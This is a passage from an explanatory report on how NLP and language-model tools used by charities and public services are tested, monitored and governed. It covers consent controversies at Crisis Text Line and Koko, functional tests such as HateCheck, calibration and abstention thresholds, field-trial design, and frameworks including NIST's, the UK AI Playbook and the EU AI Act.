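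The charity had also claimed the support of independent watchdogs, quoting EPIC's description of it as "a model steward of personal data". EPIC replied that the quotation came from a 2018 letter about sharing data with academic researchers, and that it had never carried out a technical review, according to The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (2022). The kind of trust that Knowles and Richards describe is risky because people who can't inspect an organisation have to rely on whoever vouches for it, and in this case the quotation seemed to imply an audit that EPIC had not done.

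In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, the researcher danah boyd, a founding board member, wrote that the board had eventually accepted that it was wrong to share texters' data with Loris, and that the charity had shared no data since its change of leadership. The damage could have spread to other services, such as a similar British helpline that used Crisis Text Line's software. That helpline had been assured that Loris never got its data, but its texters had no way of checking.

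Koko, an online service where people send each other emotional support, faced a different complaint about consent. In January 2023, co-founder Rob Morris wrote on Twitter that the service had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to help write messages to about 4,000 people. Helpers could edit the drafts before sending them. By Morris's account, recipients rated these messages higher than ones people had written alone, and replies arrived in half the time. Koko still withdrew the feature, because Morris thought simulated empathy felt empty once people knew a machine had helped.

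Critics accused Koko of experimenting on vulnerable people without their informed consent. Morris replied that the helpers had chosen to use the feature and that recipients saw a note that a bot had helped with the message. The note was better than secrecy, but recipients saw it only after the bot had helped answer them. They could ignore the message but couldn't choose beforehand to hear only from a person.

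Koko reported the ratings itself in a social media post, so they can't show how good the messages were. But the case illustrates why a deployer can't justify a tool by the quality of its output alone. Someone who asks a peer for support may value the reply partly because another person took the trouble to write it. In Jacovi and Miller's terms, the contract included who would write the message, so a better-worded message could still break it.

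### Who gets asked, and who can refuse

Deployers could avoid some of these breaches by asking affected people before building or buying a system. Designers call this participatory design. *Guiding Principles for Participatory Design-inspired Natural Language Processing* (Caselli, Cibin and colleagues, 2021) traces it to Scandinavia about 40 years earlier, when trade unions wanted workers to have a say in the technology they would use. The paper found little of it in language technology. A search of the ACL Anthology for the word "community" returned 100 papers, of which nine had engaged with a community of speakers in some way and none had directly involved the community in designing the software. The search is five years old and would have missed projects that used other words.

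Projects that do consult people often consult practitioners rather than the people they serve. Mokhberi, Das and Ahmed (2026), in *AMINA*, designed an AI assistant for charitable groups run by Iranian immigrants. They interviewed 27 people who work in such groups, held a design session and then had seven practitioners assess a prototype. The practitioners helped decide what the assistant should do, but the people these groups help, and whose records they keep, took no part in the study. An aid recipient in Iran might disagree with a volunteer in Toronto about which details an AI assistant should have access to.

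When people are consulted also matters. Amrute and colleagues describe an Indian start-up that sold farmers a device to detect rotting onions early. It sold no more than ten in four years, and its representative blamed the farmers for being set in their ways. The farmers already knew that some of their onions were rotting. They wanted an estimate of how much had rotted, to weigh against market prices and the workers available. The device did not use language technology, but a council could make the same mistake if it built a chatbot and only then asked clients for their opinion, when they had wanted a quicker way to reach an adviser.

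CLEAR Global's *Questions relevant to trust to discuss with crisis-affected people* (2026) gives aid agencies nine questions for these conversations. The questions cover people's hopes and concerns, what they need to feel comfortable with a tool, and when they would decide not to use one. They also cover who needs technology most but is least heard, who should take part in the design, and whom people trust to decide on the community's behalf. Under the guidance, facilitators should explain what influence the answers will have and offer private conversations to people who might not speak freely in a group.

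These questions are better than asking people whether they like a tool. The one about when people would refuse it is especially useful, because a refugee could answer that he would never use an app that stored his voice. But none of the nine is about whether the agency should drop the project. The New Jersey workshops had a similar gap. Peng and colleagues did not assume that language models belonged in peer support, but their prompts covered only opportunities, risks and ways to reduce the risks, so someone who wanted no tool at all had to say so unprompted.

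A common objection to consultation is that it can lend approval to a system without giving people any power over it. Caselli and colleagues use the term "participation washing" for exercises in which participants have no significant influence on the result. The deployer can then report that it consulted the community, which makes it harder for critics to object to the system. People who gave up their time and saw nothing change may also be less willing to trust the deployer next time.

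Some consultation is still useful despite the objection. The peer specialists pointed out that language models tend to call people patients, a word their service avoids, and that advice to exercise can upset someone who doesn't know whether she will eat tomorrow. A designer could act on both points without giving anyone a veto. The deployer's response also matters more than what people said. If the deployer publishes the objections it heard and the changes it made, outsiders can judge whether the consultation had any influence.

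Caselli and colleagues say that researchers must accept a community's refusal, even if it ends the project. That is easier for a university team than for a council that has already signed a contract. Even with a good facilitator, a deployer that means to respect a refusal would have to ask the community before committing money and say in advance which answers would make it stop.

Some communities have gone further by keeping control of the data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built its own transcription software from about 300 hours of recordings of te reo Māori speakers, whom it had asked to record themselves reading phrases. It keeps the recordings and allows others to use them only on terms meant to benefit Māori. A company that wants them has to persuade an organisation that answers to the speakers, whereas people who texted Crisis Text Line had to rely on the charity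 to restrain itself. But the broadcaster can't stop companies from training software on Māori speech they find elsewhere.

Community control also raises the question of who speaks for the community. Amrute and colleagues warn against idealising communities, which can harm their own members and enforce rules on them. A woman fleeing her husband may trust a distant translation company more than an interpreter who knows his family. If community leaders rejected the app on everyone's behalf, she would lose the option she considered safer. Individuals therefore still need to be able to choose for themselves when a community makes collective decisions about data.

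That choice is real only if refusing puts the client at little disadvantage. A client may agree to a recording because she thinks saying no will make her look difficult, or because refusing would mean a later appointment. Councils could offer typed notes at the same appointment and tell social workers not to record the refusal as a lack of cooperation. If only two clients in 100 refuse, the council won't know whether the other 98 were happy with the recording or afraid to object. To find out, it could have an independent advice charity ask a sample of them after their cases have closed.

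## How robustness is tested before and during use

Developers usually test an NLP system on held-out data, which are examples they collected along with the training data and then set aside. A good score on this data is weak evidence of robustness, because the held-out examples share the training data's gaps and labelling mistakes. A deployer also needs tests for particular faults, tests with the people who will use the system, and ongoing checks while it is in use.

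### Functional tests

A functional test checks one ability at a time, using short examples whose right answer is clear. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed the idea from software engineering and called their method CheckList. It has three types of test, which *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes. Applied to crisis line software, they might look like this:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases that the system ought to get right. The software should flag "I have taken all my tablets".
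- An invariance test changes something irrelevant and expects the same output. Replacing "Leeds" with "Bradford" should leave the score alone.
- A directional expectation test changes something relevant and expects the output to move a certain way. Adding "and nobody is home until Monday" should not lower the score.

In one of the paper's user studies, a team responsible for a commercial product found new faults in a model it had already tested extensively. In another, people using CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many faults.

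In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built such tests for software that detects hate speech. They interviewed 21 staff at 16 non-governmental organisations about what the software gets wrong. One interviewee said that people who quote an abuser to call him out get flagged themselves. To test for this, the researchers took a hateful sentence, such as one calling a group "scum", and quoted it in full alongside a harmless response, such as "Statements like that are deeply hurtful". They left a blank for the group's name and filled it with seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. Five annotators labelled each case, and at least four agreed with the intended label in 99.4% of the 3,901 cases. The researchers dropped the unclear cases, along with others made from the same templates.

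The tests covered two commercial products, Perspective and SiftNinja, and two versions of BERT, an older language model. Each version of BERT had been trained on a different one of the two Twitter datasets in which Sap and colleagues found a penalty on African American English. The table shows the share of cases each system got right.

| Cases | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
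|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| All harmless cases | 36.0% | 48.5% | 48.2% | 86.6% |
| Hate quoted to condemn it | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Hateful statement negated ("No … deserves to die") | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Hate with spaces between letters | 43.9% | 37.6% | 74.0% | 22.5% |

On held-out data, the BERT models had average F1 scores of 0.71 and 0.70, close to the best of the time. A deployer could not tell from those scores that both models label most messages condemning hate as hateful. If such messages make up 1% of the held-out data, getting every one wrong lowers a model's accuracy by only one percentage point. But they could be a large share of the messages received by a charity that supports victims of harassment, because people who report abuse usually repeat what the abuser said.

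SiftNinja missed 91% of the hateful cases. It did better than the others on quoted hate only because it flagged so little of anything, like the word list that flagged almost nothing in Arabic.

A functional test shows that a model has a fault, but not what caused it. The first BERT model got only 35% of the cases about women right, and the second only 37% of those about disabled people, though each did much better on most other groups. Because the two models have the same design, this difference points to the training data as a cause. Röttger and colleagues stress that passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a pass shows only that the model lacks one particular weakness. Their cases average nine words and have no surrounding conversation, so a model that passes could still misread a long message from a distressed client.

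### Later versions

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages, with 27 tests in most of them. It left out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent, and it adapted the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin. Native speakers wrote the 36,582 cases by hand, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023), which applied the approach to a chatbot. Sabadin and colleagues ran tests of this kind on newer moderation models and found the large gaps between English and Hindi described earlier, which an average over all languages would have hidden.

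Moderation systems increasingly use a language model that reads written rules along with each message, so a deployer could in principle fix a failed test by adding a sentence to the rules. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tried this with reclaimed slurs. They tested four general-purpose language models and four moderation systems on 300 real and constructed posts, each labelled by at least five members of the community concerned. None reliably agreed with the community, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Adding explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions, so a deployer that read only the new explanations might think the problem was solved.

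Some of those scores rely on a rough conversion. One moderation system labels each post safe or unsafe and names a type of hazard, but doesn't classify how a slur is used. Chance and Chang counted every "unsafe" label as meaning that the slur was derogatory, though the system might have flagged the post for another reason. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. But the study covers disputed language, which HateCheck had to exclude. Röttger and colleagues kept only cases with an almost undisputed answer and left out humour, so a model can do well on their tests and still fail on language that people argue about.

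The text is changing too, because more of it now comes from language models. *HateBench* (2025) tested hate speech detectors on generated text and found that Perspective correctly classified 81.5% of harmless samples from GPT-3.5, but only 46.3% of those from GPT-4. Swearing appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless samples, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. The researchers had asked for text on hateful topics, so ordinary letters should be misclassified less often. Still, if a tenant has a chatbot write an angry complaint about his landlord, a filter could flag it even though it would have passed his own wording, and testing the filter on older messages would not reveal this.

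### Subgroups and small samples

A deployer can run any of these tests separately for each dialect, age group or type of client, but finding enough cases is difficult. If a translation app makes no mistakes in 30 test sentences in Somali, its true error rate could still be almost 10%. An app with that error rate would translate all 30 correctly about one time in 20. With ten sentences, the true rate could be as high as 26%.

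HateCheck has 421 template cases for each of its seven groups, but the cases share sentence patterns, so a model that misreads one pattern fails many cases at once. The 421 cases therefore provide much less evidence than 421 independent observations would. They also vary the group that a message is about, not the group that writes it, so a charity that wants to test how software treats Somali speakers needs sentences that Somali speakers wrote.

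A charity with few test messages can collect more by paying speakers of the language to write realistic ones, or by pooling a year's cases with other charities that use the same product. The pooled figures can hide a problem that only one of the charities has. If the numbers are still small, it is more honest to report the error rate as a range. When a test finds no errors in ten sentences, reporting an error rate between 0 and 26% shows a manager why an interpreter should stay on call.

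### Small changes of wording

An invariance test checks whether irrelevant changes to cases a deployer already has alter the software's decisions. Suppose a crisis line copies 200 old messages, adding a typing mistake or changing the first name in each copy. If the software classifies 18 of the copies differently from the originals, 9% of its decisions depended on something irrelevant. The direction of the changes matters as much as the number. If 15 of the 18 went from urgent to not urgent, people who type badly when they are upset would wait longer for help.

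An LSE study tested robustness by swapping the gender in care notes and comparing the software's output for the two copies. Such tests take little work because nobody has to write a correct answer, but software that makes the same mistake on both copies passes.

Directional tests can catch some errors by changing details in a question and checking whether the answer changes when it should. *SNAP scenarios*, the set of food benefit questions that Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues published from the Los Angeles trial, marks which of a client's details can change without changing the right answer. Details such as gender make no difference for most questions, but for 25 of the 770, the right answer depends on a combination of details. For example, an elderly client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, but a younger client can't unless they are legally disabled. A chatbot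 fails the test if it gives these two clients the same answer, or if it gives men and women different answers when gender makes no difference.

The deployer's instructions to a language model need the same testing. Chance and Chang cite studies in which changes to capitalization, punctuation and the order of examples in the instructions affected a model's accuracy. But rewording made almost no difference to GPT-4o on the crisis tweets discussed earlier. Because the effect varies, a deployer has to test its own instructions on its own model.

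### Calibration

Many systems give a confidence score with each output. A system is calibrated if the scores match how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 answers with a score of 0.9 are correct. If only 75 are, the system is overconfident.

The Brier score, a common measure of how well stated probabilities match results, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). For an answer given with 0.9 confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score most.

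Confidence scores help people decide which answers to check only if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. A benefits assistant that is right 85% of the time and reports 0.85 for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give no reason to check one answer before another. Uncalibrated scores can still be useful for this. If a system's 0.9 answers are right 75% of the time and its 0.6 answers 40%, the scores are too high, but they still rank the more reliable answers above the less reliable ones.

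Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested the confidence scores of two models, Jev and Laya. Both models read written rules as a language model does, but return one of a fixed set of options with a probability. In several settings, Jev's scores were good enough to decide which posts to send to a person, although they were not consistently calibrated. Laya's scores were less useful for finding errors. The "confidence scores" a supplier advertises may be of either kind, and a deployer can find out which only by comparing them with known answers from its own cases.

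### Choosing when the system should abstain

If the system's errors get low scores, it can abstain on cases that score below a threshold and refer them to staff. Coverage is then the share of cases the system handles, and risk is its error rate on those cases.

Suppose a charity's benefits assistant receives 1,000 questions a week and would get 150 wrong if it answered them all. Staff spend six minutes on each question the assistant refers to them and get 10% of these wrong, because it refers the hard ones.

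| Threshold | Coverage | Risk | Wrong answers from the system | Questions referred | Staff hours | Wrong answers from staff | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 15% | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 8% | 64 | 200 | 20 | 20 | 84 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 4% | 24 | 400 | 40 | 40 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 3% | 12 | 600 | 60 | 60 | 72 |

The strictest threshold, 0.9, has the lowest risk, but clients do worse with it than with 0.8. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 refers another 200 questions to staff, who get 20 of them wrong, while the system would have got 12 wrong. Referral helps only if people do better than the software on the extra questions they receive, which isn't guaranteed. The caseworkers in Los Angeles, working without a chatbot, got 22% of the hard questions right.

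The best threshold also depends on how much time staff have. If the charity can spare only 30 hours a week, staff have four and a half minutes for each of 400 referrals. If hurrying raises their error rate to 20%, they would make 80 mistakes, bringing the total at a threshold of 0.8 to 104. The charity would then do better with a threshold of 0.6. A supplier who quotes risk and coverage without the referral load leaves out the staff time the charity must provide.

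Coverage can also differ between groups of clients. If the software assigns lower confidence to questions in imperfect English, it will refer more of them, and the clients who ask them will wait longer even if every answer they get is right. A deployer should count both referrals and errors by group.

Some systems decline questions on subjects they aren't meant to cover. According to Chen and colleagues, Nava's benefits chatbot says it doesn't know, or gives a link, when a question falls outside its approved sources. To test this, the deployer has to include questions the system should decline, because a test set of only answerable questions would reward a chatbot that never says it doesn't know.

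### Why model scores do not predict results with people

None of the tests so far requires users. The clearest evidence that such tests aren't enough is a randomised study of medical advice. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten. Each person had to say what the condition might be and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they would normally use, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the situations directly to the models.

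| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using a language model did no better on either task than the group using their own sources. In the conversations, people left out symptoms that a doctor would have asked about, and they often failed to pick out the right condition when a model's answer included it among several.

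The researchers also had a language model play the patient, which developers often do because it is cheap. Results with simulated patients did not predict how real people would fail. A health service that relied on exam scores and simulated conversations would have approved a tool that gave its users no benefit. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Higher scores for the model alone can't show this improvement, because the tested models were already close to perfect at naming conditions on their own.

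*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) found that the gap in accuracy between two models shrank when people used them. Online workers answered 396 questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, taken from a standard test of language models, with the help of GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than the smaller model. With people asking the questions, the gap fell to nine points, and to five if people had first tried to answer by themselves. Users worded questions less clearly than the test did, which hurt the better model. They also sometimes noticed mistakes, and the weaker model made more of them. A charity that pays for the best model on a league table may therefore see a much smaller improvement in accuracy than the difference in test scores.

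The way a model is tested alone also affects how closely its score matches the accuracy of people using it. Many published scores come from making the model reply with a single letter, and these differed from users' accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. When Chang and colleagues let the model answer freely, the difference fell to 10 points, which is still enough to change a decision about which product to buy. After the researchers trained a simulated user on some of their real conversations, its estimates tracked real users' accuracy much better. Simulation might one day be useful for routine checks, but someone would first have to collect real conversations for training.

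Accuracy is also too narrow a measure of an answer that people have to act on, because an accurate answer about contraception can still leave out when to see a doctor. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) collected some 14,000 questions that about 9,000 people in Nepal asked a chatbot in Nepali. Only 35.1% of the conversations were accurate, adequate, concise and free of safety gaps.

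### A sound field trial

Tests with volunteers and invented cases come before real use. A field trial then shows what happens when people are busy and the results have real consequences. For example, a charity with 20 offices might run a field trial to find out whether a benefits chatbot helps its clients.

The trial needs a comparison group, because a new tool often comes with training, attention and rule changes that could also affect the results. The charity could randomly choose the ten offices that get the chatbot first. Choosing whole offices rather than individual advisers stops colleagues from passing the chatbot's answers to the comparison group. The other offices should keep using their current resources, such as a manual or a specialist helpline, since the chatbot has to improve on those.

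Adding groups to a trial can separate the effects of a product's parts. In a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) gave one group messages from fixed templates, another the same messages reworded by a language model, and a third the reworded messages plus counselling. With 26 to 28 people in each group, though, such a trial can detect only large effects. The chatbot temporarily lost access to the participants' food diaries, and the researchers had to retrain the counselling model. Researchers need to specify in the trial plan how they will treat the results if the software changes partway through.

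Planting errors can show how often advisers notice mistakes. The asylum pilots could not measure this because specialists removed the bad summaries before advisers saw them. The charity could plant errors in practice cases mixed into each adviser's week. Someone has to confirm the right answers first, as two auditors did for each question in Gosciak and colleagues' Los Angeles trial. Planting errors in live cases would be wrong unless someone could be certain of removing them before the client acted. The errors should also be about as rare as real ones. If one practice answer in five is wrong, advisers will become suspicious and catch more than they normally would. If only 3% are wrong, the charity needs 2,000 practice answers to get 60 errors, and its estimate of the detection rate will still have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

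The most important outcome is what happens to the client. Three months later, a specialist who doesn't know which office handled the case could check whether the client was receiving the right amount. This takes many more people than a test of the software. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 85% in correct awards, the charity would need about 900 clients in each group, plus extra because clients of the same office tend to be alike. Nava's pilot followed 61 caseworkers in six organisations and a comparison group, but Chen and colleagues call the evidence on caseworkers' burden inconclusive because the numbers were small and too few people answered the final survey. The pilot also didn't track what clients received.

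Finally, the trial needs a stopping rule, written before the trial starts. Some errors should stop it at once, such as advice that leads a client to give up a benefit she can't get back. For lesser errors, the charity can set a limit. Suppose it accepts serious mistakes in 1% of answers, checks 200 answers a month, and stops the trial if it finds six or more. The trial then has less than a 2% chance of stopping by bad luck in any one month if the true rate is 1%, and about an 80% chance of stopping in the first month if the true rate is 4%. Neither the supplier nor the project's manager should apply the rule.

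All this has to be planned while the rollout can still be changed, because once every office has the chatbot, there is no comparison group left. The UK government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* tells departments to consult evaluation specialists as early as possible in a project's design.

### Monitoring after launch

A trial tests one version of a system over one period, and accuracy can fall later as language, clients or the product changes. Most deployers can get warning of this from audits of a sample of outputs, complaints, and records of when staff override the system.

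A sampled audit is the only one of the three that can find errors nobody has noticed. A random sample is wasteful, however. If a tenth of clients write in a minority language, a random audit of 100 answers will include only about ten of theirs. The charity could check 50 answers from each group instead. Suppose it finds two errors in the majority's answers and ten in the minority's. The error rates are 4% and 20%, and the overall rate is 5.6%, because nine tenths of answers have the lower rate. A manager who added up the 12 errors would report a rate of 12% and cause needless alarm about the service as a whole. A random sample might have missed the high error rate in the minority's answers. Audits still miss rare disasters and any error that the auditor can't see from the file, such as an answer that overlooks something the client said but no one wrote down.

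Complaints can reveal those errors, since the client knows what she said. But she has to notice the mistake and feel safe enough to object. An asylum seeker is unlikely to complain about an office he depends on. A fall in complaints may mean that the service has improved or that people have given up on it. Complaints therefore help identify kinds of error, but they are nearly useless for estimating how common those errors are. One confirmed complaint is reason enough to search other files for the same fault.

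Software can log overrides automatically, but the logs are easy to misread. Suppose advisers changed 12% of a chatbot's answers in January and 6% in June. The chatbot may have improved, or the advisers may be paying less attention. To tell which, the charity has to audit answers that advisers accepted. If the share of wrong answers among them stayed at 3%, the advisers are probably still paying attention, but if it rose from 3% to 8%, they probably aren't. Logs also miss corrections that staff make outside the software, for example after pasting a summary into the case file.

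The charity can add every confirmed error, however it was found, to its own set of functional tests and rerun the set each time the supplier changes the model or someone edits the instructions. This catches known faults if they return, but not new ones, so the audits have to continue.

### Evaluation in stages

Few charities could do all of this at once. The Agency Fund, which supports non-profits that develop such tools, worked with the Center for Global Development and the research network J-PAL on a framework that divides the work into stages. The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* explains that engineers used "evaluation" to mean quick tests of a model, while economists used it to mean long randomised trials. Neither is enough on its own. A later edition, the Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), drew on 30 experts and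 sets a minimum for each of four levels.

| Level | Question | Minimum evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the system perform as intended? | 30 to 50 test items with expert review, pass marks set in advance, at least one measure of safety |
| Product | Do people use it and come back? | Automatic logs of first and repeated use, conversations with users, tests of improvements |
| User | Does it change what people think, feel or do? | One measure of behaviour and a short survey, an early warning of harm, a check against real outcomes |
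| Impact | Does it improve people's lives? | A comparison group large enough to study subgroups, a fixed version or only a few versions, data on costs |

Some steps beyond the minimum are important for social services, especially red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try hostile or unusual inputs. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* advises funders to match their demands to a product's stage of development and not to ask for an impact evaluation too early. That is sensible because a trial of a chatbot that still gets basic questions wrong would waste money and expose clients to its mistakes. IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* argues for adding process evaluations, which check whether staff use a tool as planned. Without one, a charity whose trial finds no benefit can't tell whether the chatbot was ineffective or nobody used it.

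FarmerChat, which gives farming advice to about 1.6 million farmers in six countries, shows how the levels work in practice. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, co-written by the head of the organisation behind FarmerChat, reports that retraining the model raised the share of correct responses it retrieved in one test from 0.26 to above 0.5. Dropping a long registration form raised completed sign-ups by 21%. In a survey in Kenya, about seven in ten users said they had acted on the advice. Randomised trials of FarmerChat's effects on farmers are under way.

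The example also shows a weakness in treating the levels as steps. Over a million people were using the service while its model still missed a large share of correct responses on that test, and before anyone had measured whether farmers were better off. Seven in ten people acting on the advice is a good result only if the advice is right. That risk may be acceptable for pest control, but if a service tells people whether to claim asylum support or how much medicine to take, its deployer should look for harm from the first day of real use, whatever level the product has reached.

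The first level's minimum of 50 items is also too small for most of the services discussed here. A system could pass all 50 and still have a true error rate of nearly 6%. If the items cover five languages equally, each language has only ten, and a system that passes all ten could still get one answer in four wrong in that language.

The second level suits some services poorly. Repeated use is a reasonable sign of value in an app that farmers can ignore, but a benefits claimant may return because the first answer did not help, and an asylum applicant has no choice about the software that summarises his interview. For tools that practitioners use on other people's behalf, a better measure at the third level would be how many planted errors the practitioners catch, which the playbook's minimum allows but does not require.

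## Frameworks for judging trustworthiness

Governments, standards agencies and aid organisations have published frameworks to help decide which test results matter, how good they must be and who should check them. Most are voluntary or apply only to government, though the European Union's AI Act is law. The frameworks cover mostly the same questions, but few require an outsider to check the answers.

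Suppose a charity in Ireland runs a text line for people in crisis and also takes messages from Britain. About 10,000 people text it each month. The charity rents a large language model and has written instructions for it to score each new message for urgency. Counsellors answer the highest-scoring messages first. The charity wants to tell its funders and the people who text it that the system is trustworthy. To do so, it has to support four claims: the system finds urgent messages, it works across dialects, counsellors catch its errors, and people know about it and can object.

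### Voluntary frameworks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, released its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions. For the charity, "govern" would mean deciding who is responsible for the system, and "map" would mean describing who texts and what could happen if a message waits. "Measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers acting on the results, for example by switching the system off. Each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk, so one charity could accept a recall that another rejects, even if both follow the framework carefully.

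In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI to its framework. An unofficial summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, lists the profile's 12 risks. Those that matter most to the charity are harmful bias, dependence on suppliers' components, and "human-AI configuration", which includes people relying too much on a system.

NIST is revising the framework. According to a notice added to the online edition (NIST, 2023), the White House used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The guidance on bias, which supports testing by dialect, could change as a result, so the charity should record which version it used.

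The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a group of independent experts set up by the European Commission, wrote *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). It turns seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness and accountability, into questions that an organisation answers about its own system. Many of the questions suit the charity well, such as whether it has procedures to stop users relying on the system too much and to handle outputs with low confidence scores. In a footnote, the group warns that accuracy may be the wrong measure and suggests monitoring false positives and false negatives.

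The charity could answer yes to most of these questions without showing that its system works. For example, it could truthfully report that it monitors accuracy while the system misses half of the urgent messages. The list has no pass mark, and the experts decline to guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the seven requirements. Some questions cover outside audits, but an organisation can answer no and carry on. The experts suggest that designers, data scientists, front-line staff, lawyers, procurement staff and managers complete the list together. Their examples don't include anyone the system affects, although a later question covers involving the widest possible range of people in the design.

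The humanitarian tools from CLEAR Global start with those people. Besides the trust questions described earlier, they include a checklist for whoever leads the conversation. Beforehand, she confirms that she has identified power imbalances and allowed enough time. Afterwards, she records what she learned without naming anyone, tells participants what will happen with it, and plans when to report progress. The charity could hold these conversations with people who have used its line and are no longer in crisis. The evidence would be a record of what they said and what the charity changed.

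The facilitator completes the checklist herself, and the last item is to check whether the conversation has strengthened trust. Stronger trust is a doubtful measure of success. If former texters learn that the system misses one urgent message in five, they may well trust it less, and by Jacovi and Miller's test they would be right to.

### The UK government's rules for itself

The UK has no general AI law, but the Government Digital Service published the AI Playbook for the UK Government in February 2025 and has since updated it. The Open Rights Group's legal opinion on the asylum tools, written by barristers, treats the Playbook's ten principles as steps in a procedure. The principles include knowing AI's limitations (Principle 1), keeping meaningful human control at the right stage (Principle 4), being open and collaborative (Principle 7) and having the right assurance in place (Principle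 10). The government expects departments and other public bodies to follow these principles, but the Playbook does not create an inspector to check that they do.

Outsiders can still use the Playbook as a standard. The barristers did so and concluded that the Home Office was failing to follow it in significant respects, or that there were serious concerns that it was failing to. One of their complaints, a useful warning to the charity, was that the Home Office had asked users of its country information search tool how confident they were in the tool's accuracy instead of measuring that accuracy.

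Central government departments must also publish algorithmic transparency records for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. Each record has a short summary in plain language, then a longer section on who is responsible for the tool, how it works, what data it uses, what part people play in the decision and what risks the department has found. Publication allows outsiders to question the department's claims but doesn't show that they are true, because the department writes the record itself.

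Neither set of rules binds the charity, but a council or health service that pays for the text line could write similar requirements into its contract, and the charity could publish a record voluntarily.

### What the AI Act counts as high-risk

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text with the changes made in July 2026. An annex lists the high-risk uses, and three of them resemble tools used on social problems:

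- evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or granting, reducing or reclaiming them, by or on behalf of a public authority
- helping authorities examine asylum applications, including judging how reliable the evidence is
- evaluating and classifying emergency calls, setting priorities for sending emergency services, and triaging patients in emergency healthcare

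An asylum authority in an EU country that wanted a summary tool like the Home Office's would have to consider the second of these uses. A chatbot that only explains benefit rules would probably not be high-risk, because it doesn't evaluate anyone's eligibility.

It is unclear whether the charity's ranking counts as classifying emergency calls. The people who text the charity have not dialled an emergency number, but some are in immediate danger, and if counsellors call ambulances, the ranking affects how soon they call.

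The Act exempts some systems with listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work for a decision. The exemption probably wouldn't help the charity, because it never covers systems that profile people. Profiling means using software to evaluate personal matters, such as someone's health or behaviour, from their data. Scoring how much danger a texter is in seems to fit this definition.

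The charity might also have more duties than it expects. The Act distinguishes the deployer of a system from the provider, who develops it and puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge. The charity may have become the provider as well when it wrote instructions that turn a general language model into a tool for ranking emergencies. It would then have to produce the technical documentation and run the tests. When someone turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, the company behind that system must normally help the new provider with this work, unless it has clearly ruled out such uses.

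### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't give a figure for "appropriate". Article 9 requires providers to test against measures and thresholds set in advance, but providers choose the thresholds. In Article 15, robustness mainly means coping with errors and faults, including those that arise when people use the system. Article 10 covers differences in language by requiring test data to represent the people and setting the system is for.

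Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These conditions cover much of what a reviewer needs, but neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. The Act requires two people to confirm an output separately only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database.

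Article 27 requires an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before a high-risk system's first use. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers. A charity that runs a crisis line for a health service would probably be covered. It would have to describe:

- how, when and how often it will use the system
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what harm they risk
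- how people will oversee the system
- what the charity will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The charity would then notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products, but would not need its approval. Article 27 also doesn't require the charity to consult the people affected. The 2026 amendment lets deployers reuse relevant parts of any data protection assessment they have already done, and the Commission's AI Office has to provide a template.

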